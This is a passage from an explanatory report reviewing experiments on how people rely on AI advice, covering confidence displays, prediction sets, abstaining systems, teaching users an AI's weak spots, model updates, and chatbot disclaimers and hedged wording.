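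Distrust also spread to the type of question the mistakes hadn't affected. When the mistakes affected only mathematics questions or only trivia, average bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected type and 0.5 cents on the other. A burst of confident errors on unusual inputs could therefore lead people to underuse the system on ordinary ones.

The game probably exaggerates this reaction. Although the researchers call the normal answers calibrated, every normal answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so five confident mistakes broke a pattern that had held without exception. Real confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly, and people who are used to occasional confident errors may react less to a few more. Participants also learned within seconds whether an answer was right, while a doctor may find out months later or never, and so keep trusting a score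 that is wrong.

### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reported that overstating an AI's confidence can make the people it advises more accurate. Participants chose between two answers in tasks that involved dating paintings, recognising American cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. They marked their answer and how sure they were on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

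People changed their response about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose a new way of displaying confidence. If A is the raw score behind the advice, the display shows

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)·(α|A| + β))).

α and β change the displayed confidence but not the recommendation. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. A larger α makes it rise faster, and β sets a minimum. With β at 1, the display never shows less than 73% confidence in the recommended answer.

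In a test with British participants, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, compared with the unexaggerated one. Accuracy also improved among Americans on nearly all of the four tasks, with larger gains on the two where the advice was most accurate.

One would expect this if exaggeration simply makes people follow more advice. By the formula from the section on theory, making people 10 points more willing to adopt any advice that contradicts them changes their accuracy by 0.10 × (p_AI − p_H). People dated 64% of paintings correctly on their own in the first round of data collection, and the advice in the later test was 90% accurate, so the gain would be 2.6 points. On the unusual cases in the worked example, where the AI is right 55% of the time and the person 70%, the same display would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. An overconfident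 model exaggerates in the same way on these unusual inputs, where doing so makes people less accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say the method isn't ready for practical use. Their participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they never learned when a confident recommendation was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment had a different design and didn't study how miscalibration affects people over time. Exaggerating the system's confidence may help people for an hour but damage their trust over a longer period.

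### How a prediction set works

A confidence score reduces the model's uncertainty to one number. A prediction set shows which answers remain plausible. To build sets that contain the right answer 95% of the time, a designer takes four steps:

1. Set aside a *calibration set* of labelled images that the classifier has never seen.
2. For each of these images, rank the possible labels from most to least probable, and add up the probabilities from the top of the list down to the correct label.
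3. Find the threshold that 95% of these totals do not exceed.
4. For a new image, go down the ranked list and include every label whose running total is within the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.96 and the classifier gives a new photograph a 60% probability of showing a leopard, 25% a jaguar, 10% a cheetah and 4% a lion. The running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, so the set contains the leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. If the classifier had spread its probability evenly over ten animals, the set would have contained nine. Some versions add a penalty for improbable labels to keep the sets small.

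If s(x, y) is the running total for label y on image x, and q is the threshold, the set and its guarantee are

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}, with P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is 0.05 for a rate of 95%. The guarantee doesn't require good probabilities. A poor classifier will simply produce longer lists.

The 95% guarantee requires the new image to come from the same population as the calibration set. The total for its correct label is then equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration totals, so it has a 95% chance of being within the threshold. After a shift, correct labels tend to be further down the list, and their totals exceed the threshold more often. If only 80% of those totals are within the threshold, the sets contain the right answer 80% of the time, and users see no sign of the change on the screen.

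Even without a shift, the 95% is an average over all inputs. If one image in ten is atypical, a system could cover 97% of typical images and only 77% of atypical ones and still reach 95% overall. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this kind of shortfall on ImageNet. They improved coverage by grouping images by atypicality and confidence and setting a separate threshold for each group. This increased the average set size from 4.2 labels to 9.1 with one common method but reduced it from 21.3 to 15.6 with another.

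### Prediction sets on ordinary and corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether people benefit from seeing prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels. Their 600 participants chose from 1,000 labels for each photograph. A quarter had no AI help. The others saw either the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities, built to include the correct label 95% of the time. Everyone could search the full list of labels.

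Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 out-of-distribution ones, which the researchers made by adding severe blur, snow or frost. The researchers called an image hard if the model gave the correct label a low probability, and also sorted images by the size of their prediction sets.

On easy corrupted images, where the model's first choice was always right, people shown only that choice answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 86% for those shown ten labels and 80% for those shown a prediction set. A longer list gave people more chances to pick a wrong label.

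The hard corrupted images come closest to the subject of this report, because here the model's first choice was almost always wrong.

| Hard corrupted images | No AI | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, the top label made people less accurate than they were alone, even though its probability was displayed. The prediction set helped greatly in the first row and made almost no difference in the second, where people did fairly well without any AI. A very long prediction set indicates that the image was hard for the model, but a person may still recognise it.

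The benefit probably came more from the labels in the lists than from people taking a list's length as a warning. On the hard corrupted images, the prediction sets included the right label 90% of the time. The top ten labels included it for only 60% of the images in the first row and 20% in the second.

Length mattered more on hard ordinary images. People with prediction sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 52. The researchers suspect that people tire of searching long lists. But the images with longer sets were also harder for the model and may have been harder for people, so length may not explain the whole difference. On hard corrupted images, people with longer sets did no worse.

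The experiment didn't test what happens when the guarantee fails badly. Coverage stayed at 90% or more on the corrupted images that participants saw, and was usually around 80% on other selections. A larger failure would probably be harmful, because people who choose only from the set can't find the right label if it's missing. On the corrupted images, 48% of people with prediction sets chose all their answers from the sets, compared with 25% of those with ten labels and 3% of those with one. Each row of the table is also based on only ten images.

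Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them most. They would have paid between $1.70 and $1.84 to keep whichever one they had, about twice what any of the displays added to their earnings.

### Splitting the advice by data type

A system can also show its uncertainty by revealing whether different kinds of evidence lead to the same answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw explanations.

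Participants overrode the combined verdict in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, largely because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, a difference (discrimination) of 11 percentage points. They could tell correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, but not well enough to be more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

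| Display | Uptake of right advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose with the richer displays because people followed more advice, most of which was right. Discrimination hardly changed, and the small differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

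Showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications had an effect only when the two agreed. People then followed correct advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). They took agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

Ignoring the disagreements was not an error, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants didn't know this and received no feedback, so the result shows that people don't spontaneously treat disagreement as a warning. It doesn't show how they would respond if disagreement predicted errors, or if the cars were unlike those the model was trained on.

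### Systems that abstain

A system can also keep doubtful answers to itself and leave those cases to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied such a system for photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Their model gives each image a score m(x) between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system abstains if

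θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂.

The designer sets the two limits to maximize the combined accuracy of people and model without sending people too many images. In a test on about 150,000 images, the system abstained on 1,297. The model was right on only 57.7% of those 1,297, compared with 97.8% of the rest. People would have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000.

This calculation assumes that people judge an image equally well whatever they know about the AI. To test this, the researchers showed 80 images to 198 people. The AI had deferred on all of these images, and they were chosen so that its predictions were right on exactly half. For each image, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. The two figures marked "about" were calculated from published averages.

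| | Prediction withheld | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% right | about 56.5% right |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

The notice helped even when there was no advice to reject. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concluded the image was difficult and looked more carefully, though they didn't measure how long people spent looking. Such a notice can therefore improve judgment by drawing attention to the case, whether or not it changes trust in the AI.

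Showing the prediction did harm because the images the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too. When the model was right, most people would have been right without it, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easy to mislead, and its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 42%. When the notice appeared next to the same wrong prediction, accuracy no longer fell below chance.

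Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. The system abstains only on middling scores, so it would still give advice when it is confident but wrong about an unusual image. A system meant for unfamiliar inputs would need another trigger for abstaining, such as an atypicality score.

### Withholding advice or flagging it

In the Serengeti experiment, withholding the prediction and telling people so worked better than showing it with a notice, by about three points. But the researchers had made the model wrong half the time, which favours withholding. Other comparisons found smaller differences. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, hiding the AI's uncertain assessments lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

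The earlier formula for accuracy with AI advice shows what the choice depends on. If the system withholds its advice, accuracy is simply p_H, the person's own. Showing the advice is better when

(1 − p_H)·p_AI·H > p_H·(1 − p_AI)·F,

where H and F are again the shares of right and wrong advice that people adopt when it contradicts them. The left side counts the mistakes that the advice corrects and the right side those that it causes. On the unusual cases in the worked example, with the person right 70% of the time and the AI 55%, people would have to adopt right advice about 1.9 times as readily as wrong advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the shares were 34% and 20%, a ratio of 1.7. At those rates, showing the advice without a flag gives 69.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the 70% from withholding it.

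Now suppose a flag lowers both shares by 10 points, to 24% and 10%. Accuracy rises to 70.8%, which is higher than when the advice is withheld, even though the flag only makes people warier. People still benefit from some of the AI's correct answers and adopt fewer of its wrong ones. However, the differences are small, and a flag has this advantage only if people heed it, whereas withholding advice works even if they aren't paying attention.

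The choice between withholding advice and showing uncertainty matters more when people do poorly on their own. On the hard corrupted photographs with shorter prediction sets, withholding the model's top label would have raised accuracy from 17% to 24%. Replacing that label with a prediction set raised it to 45%.

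## Experiments on whether people can learn where an AI fails

A warning or a low confidence score is most useful to someone who already has some idea of what the AI does badly. Someone who knows its weaknesses well may not need either. People learn about some of these weaknesses by using the system, and researchers have also tried to teach people about them.

### What people infer from a few answers

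In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people judge a language model they have barely used. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

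For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. To study the exceptions, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A mistake about chemistry would probably make people doubt the AI's answers about metabolism. A mistake on an easy question about colour would also make them doubt its answers about chemistry, but a correct answer to the same question would do little to reassure them.

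These would be sensible inferences about a person, since someone who fails easy questions usually fails hard ones too. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux describe a similar habit of expecting AI to find hard what humans find hard. Language models often don't fit this pattern. Llama-2 70B, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, solved an economics problem about saving and spending but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed one with almost the same wording. In both pairs, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones may not be where people expect them.

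A more capable model can be worse to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model will correctly answer every question the user gives it, and the second will correctly answer two thirds.

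To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight language models. They scored each expectation as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. This weight corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α at 1, or a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. With α at 99, or a threshold of 99%, it had the worst.

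The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A plausible reason is that a model that is usually right gives people more correct answers to generalise from, so they expect too much of it on the questions it gets wrong. But the scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1, and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain GPT-4's last place. The scores also imply that people would, on average, have given each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. This finding is more secure than the ranking, although it too rests on predicted beliefs.

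### Cases that look unusual only to the person or only to the model

People judge whether a case is unusual by their own experience and what they can see. How a model handles the case depends on its training data and the features it receives, so it may do well on a case that looks unusual to a person and badly on one that looks ordinary.

The young defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiments would look ordinary to most people, but they were out-of-distribution for the model. Conversely, any buyer would find a flat with black walls and ceilings strange, but a model that uses only bathrooms and floor area would price it like any other flat of that size. The buyer might subtract the cost of repainting from the model's estimate, but has no reason to trust the model less about everything else.

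*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take a prescribed medicine, a fact missing from the records the AI uses. The AI may have the latest trends in the patient's test results, which the doctor hasn't seen. Two patients can then look the same to the doctor but differ in the AI's data. If the AI is right about one and wrong about the other, the doctor can't see why, and the AI's mistakes seem random even if they follow a strict rule.

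People left to themselves may even rely on an AI more where it performs worse. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin found this in an experiment with out-of-distribution cases. In Liu and colleagues' tasks about defendants, by contrast, people agreed with the AI less often on out-of-distribution cases. People in Chiang and Yin's experiment may have relied on the AI more because unfamiliar cases also made them doubt themselves. That would be reasonable only if their own accuracy had fallen further than the AI's.

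### Learning by trial and error

Bansal and colleagues built a game to find out what kinds of AI failure people can learn. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line and had to decide whether each one was defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation, which they could accept or replace by pressing a button that computed the right answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and didn't expect players to learn it, so players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

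If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting its advice pays on average

4p − 16(1 − p) cents,

which is positive only when p is above 80%.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object with a certain combination of features, such as being small and circular, and right about all others. Players learned this gradually from the result of each round. One player began by rejecting Marvin's advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player realised that colour was irrelevant only after several more losses. Most of that player's mistakes came before round 45.

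Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Randomness in the errors made learning harder still:

| Marvin's error rate on the problem objects | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting advice on other objects | Did players learn when to accept? |
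|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Barely |

The share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100% over time in the first three versions but stayed close to 50% in the last. This is discouraging because the last version most resembles a real AI system, which makes some mistakes on ordinary cases and gets some unusual ones right.

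The payoffs may explain part of this failure. In the last version, accepting advice on the other objects earned a quarter as much on average, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents each time. A cautious player who had worked out the pattern might still have pressed the button every time, and the researchers would have counted that as wrong on most objects.

In other ways, the experiment made learning look easier than it is. As in the betting game described earlier, players found out at once whether they had chosen well. The researchers also left out the quarter of workers with the lowest scores, to remove people who weren't trying, but some of the workers they left out may have been trying and failing to learn.

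### Telling people how accurate the AI is on each kind of case

If developers already know where an AI fails, they can tell people instead of leaving them to discover the pattern themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how often an AI was right about a particular kind of case. Like an outlier warning, the statement appeared on the case, but it described the AI's record rather than how unusual the input was.

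The 225 participants, 25 in each of nine groups, did one of three tasks. They spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI's answers, and some had the answers and the descriptions. Everyone with the AI heard that it was 90% accurate. The researchers had in fact fixed its answers so that each person saw the following:

| Cases | Number | AI's accuracy | Example from the bird task |
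|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 95% | Any of ten species |
| First weak group | 5 | 40% | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| Second weak group | 5 | 20% | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. This was not true on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. People with the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall, on any task, than people who had the AI without them.

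The descriptions clearly helped people reject wrong advice in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on this group than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. These participants could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look, so they had a usable alternative to the AI's answer.

In the hotel review task, the AI was right about only 20% of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review could only be truthful or fake, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right about 80% of them. Yet participants who read the 20% figure were not significantly more accurate on these reviews than those who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions didn't give people enough to act on. To use the figure, participants had to realize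 that when an AI is usually wrong about a yes-or-no question, the opposite of its answer is usually right.

Among people with descriptions, accuracy rose during the review task by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points from the first review to the last. It rose about half as fast among those who identified birds. People may therefore need practice before descriptions help them, but the researchers found this trend only in an exploratory analysis. With five cases per person in each weak group, the experiment could also have missed benefits large enough to be useful.

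Cabrera and colleagues also report that descriptions of the weak groups encouraged people to follow the AI on the other cases. This would resemble the effect of an outlier warning on cases that have no warning. Following the AI more would have helped here, since it was right on 95% of those other cases. But people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate on those cases than people who had the AI alone, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

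### Teaching rules before people start

A lesson given beforehand leaves nothing on the screen to remind people, and they have to recognise the relevant cases themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the production of such lessons. Their method has four steps:

1. Record how people perform alone, and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
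2. Search the data for groups of similar cases on which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or fail to when they should.
3. Ask a language model to describe each group in words. Correct the description by showing it cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Teach each group as a short lesson. The learner answers an example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the rule and looks through more cases from the group. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

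The researchers illustrate the method with the rule that a person looking for traffic lights should ignore the AI on highways at night. On the screen they show from the experiment, the advice for a similar group is the opposite, to rely on the AI for pictures mostly of highways at night in clear weather. The first rule sounds plausible because darkness makes pictures harder to read, but people can easily get such rules backwards by relying on common sense. The rules have to come from data about the particular AI and its users.

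In the experiments, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, or answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Each version had about 50 participants.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, rules shown on the case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
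| Person with AI, after lessons, rules shown on the case | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over having the AI without lessons. People pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of pictures after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them, so the improvement didn't come from making people warier.

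People and the AI were almost equally accurate on their own, so a general change in how much participants relied on the AI could not have produced the gain either. Participants must have become better at choosing when to use the AI, or better at finding traffic lights.

The second possibility is hard to exclude, because the lessons included practice with feedback. Another group, who practised on examples without reading any rules, scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules mattered. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, little more than would be expected by chance, and the lessons also used different methods to choose the examples.

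On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to the AI being much more accurate than people and giving convincing explanations. The rules may also have been too vague. One covered questions on topics such as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics, where the AI was often wrong, but people would struggle to recognise that mix as a group. In the example screen shown in the paper, people are told to ignore the AI under this rule on a question about which trait a child could inherit from his father, even though the AI's answer, a gap between the teeth, is correct.

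Another approach is to teach people to solve the task the way the AI does. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested short tutorials on the patterns that models use to detect fake hotel reviews. People improved somewhat but remained well behind the models, and tutorials based on simple models helped more than those based on complex ones. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who know a model's patterns would notice when those patterns stop working.

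### Specific rules and general lessons

A course could teach that AI systems make more mistakes on cases unlike their training data, rather than teaching particular weaknesses. Such a course is easier to prepare because nobody has to find the weaknesses first. But people still have to work out which cases are unlike the training data, and a case that is unusual for the model may look ordinary to them.

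If people can't identify the cases where the AI fails, a lesson about those failures will probably just make them follow the AI less overall. In the worked example from the section on theory, the AI is right 86.5% of the time overall and the person 70%. If the lesson made people 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer on every case, their accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points. The same drop on unusual cases alone would raise their accuracy on those cases by 1.5 points.

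An experiment on debugging came close to the first outcome. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) starts from the problem that a system's stated accuracy comes from a fixed set of test cases and is a poor guide to how it will do on out-of-distribution ones. It tested whether 234 people would judge an AI's advice better after examining its performance critically, as a programmer looks for faults in software. People relied on the AI less after the exercise, but their reliance was no more appropriate. Seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have put them off its good advice too.

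General information about a system doesn't seem to be enough either. Everyone in Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, including those who had no lessons, read an introduction covering the AI's training data, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy on groups where it did unusually well or badly. In the traffic light task, people who had read only this introduction were no more accurate with the AI than without it. The successful lessons also had people answer examples and learn from their mistakes, so telling people about a group where the AI does badly may do little unless they also practise recognising it.

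Specific rules are of limited use for unusual inputs because someone must have enough examples of a failure to describe it. The experiments on taught rules and accuracy descriptions tested people on the same kinds of case that the researchers had used to identify the AI's weaknesses. None of them taught people about one kind of shift and then tested them on another. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* asked people to choose in advance which kinds of case they would leave to an AI. It suggested that this choice may be harder under a shift, because the model's behaviour is then more likely to rest on accidental patterns in its training data.

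### When the model changes

Even a well-learned rule about where an AI fails can become wrong when developers update the AI. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the 100 it gets wrong are all the cases of one recognisable kind. People who have learned this use their own judgment on those 100, where they are right 70% of the time, and follow the AI on the rest. Together they get 970 cases right.

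An update then fixes all 100 mistakes but introduces 50 new ones among the other 900 cases, so the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. People who keep to the old rule still override the model on the 100 cases it now gets right, and accept all 50 new mistakes. They get 70 of those 100 cases right and 850 of the other 900, or 920 in total. The update has therefore lowered their accuracy from 97% to 92%, and they would now do better to follow the model every time.

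Bansal and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same group in which this happened with real players. Updating to a more accurate model hurt the joint performance of people and AI when the new model made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. The researchers recommend training new models to avoid such mistakes, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. They measure an update's *backward compatibility* as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, it is 850 out of 900, or 94%.

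Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each new model, which is easy when the descriptions appear on the screen. Memorised lessons are harder to replace, since people must unlearn the old rule as well as learn the new one. No experiment has tested either the descriptions or the taught rules with a model that changed partway through. A general lesson about unfamiliar cases would still be true after an update, but people would have to find the new model's weak spots themselves.

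## Experiments with chatbots, disclaimers and hedged answers

Most of the systems described so far did one job, such as pricing flats or reading X-rays. A chatbot built on a language model will answer almost anything, which makes unusual inputs harder to recognise. Someone who asks about a medicine can rarely tell whether the training data included thousands of pages about it or only two, and a question that seems ordinary to them may concern something that people have seldom written about.

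Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that language models can present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. They add that a system with so many uses can seem competent at everything when it is not. Many researchers worry that fluent writing makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

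Chatbot users usually get one of two kinds of cue. A general disclaimer, such as a line under the chat window, is the same for every answer. A hedge or a highlighted word appears with some answers and not others. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. If m is the message,

P(wrong | m) / P(right | m) = [P(m | wrong) / P(m | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)].

For a general disclaimer, the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1, so the odds that an answer is wrong don't change. Suppose instead that a chatbot hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and that one answer in ten is wrong. In 1,000 answers, it hedges 40 wrong ones and 45 right ones. A hedged answer then has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with about 7% for an unhedged one.

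### General disclaimers

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a familiar disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. A randomly chosen half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

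Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to make much difference. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

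The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the 15% rate. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so no advice was clearly wrong. The experiment could therefore test whether a disclaimer makes people follow advice less often, but not whether it helps them reject errors.

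Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, could test both, because they controlled whether the advice was right. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. There were four versions of the advice:

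- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the full context
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

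| Logic questions | Uptake of right advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer worked best, although it was the only one of the three changes that gave no information about the answer. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often and, if anything, followed right advice slightly more often. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. A logic question also contains everything needed to check the answer, so a reminder to check can be useful.

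The evidence for this benefit is weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the uptake of right advice by the uptake of wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from about 1.2 to 1.6, but this was the only statistically significant result among 12 such comparisons, and one could easily occur by chance. The four versions also did not differ significantly in final accuracy on the logic questions, of which there were only two.

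The ratio can also make a message look like a small success when the message only makes people follow less advice. If uptake of right and wrong plain advice both fell by 15 points, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.24, but discrimination would stay at 10 points.

The disclaimer had no such benefit on the jars. The share of people who moved more than halfway towards better advice fell from 80% to 74%, and the share who moved that far towards unhelpful advice fell from 61% to 53%. Neither change was significant. If both are real, the disclaimer mostly made people follow less advice. People can't count hidden chickpeas in a photograph, so they had little way to act on a reminder to check.

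Participants saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it over longer periods, and that it may work best for new or occasional users.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews a wider set of studies and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues it covers. In one study, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false claims. Disclaimers may appeal to organisations because they are cheap and might limit liability, but according to the review they probably don't offer much legal protection. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

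EMARKETER, a market research company, reports a study in which the share of AI answers to medical queries that contained a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to 1% in 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

### Hedged wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) varied the opening phrase of a chatbot's answers to trivia questions and measured how often people relied on those answers instead of looking them up themselves.

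| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People responded far more strongly to these phrases than to the displays of numerical confidence in earlier experiments. One likely reason is that they could look up the answer themselves, which is simpler than pricing a flat or interpreting an X-ray. A person who can easily check loses little by rejecting every hedged answer. Where checking is hard, rejecting them all would waste many correct answers. In the example at the start of this section, slightly more than half of the hedged answers were right.

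Small changes in wording also mattered. People relied on "pretty certain" answers 28 percentage points more often than on "pretty sure" ones, though few writers would intend such a large difference. A model that alternates between these phrases for variety could change how much people rely on it even when its confidence is the same.

In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues added hedges to a search engine's answers to medical questions, which were generated by a language model. Some hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", and others were impersonal. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that the first-person hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People's accuracy improved, so with this experiment's mix of answers, they gained more by rejecting errors than they lost by doubting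 correct answers. The first-person hedges also made people slower and less confident in the system.

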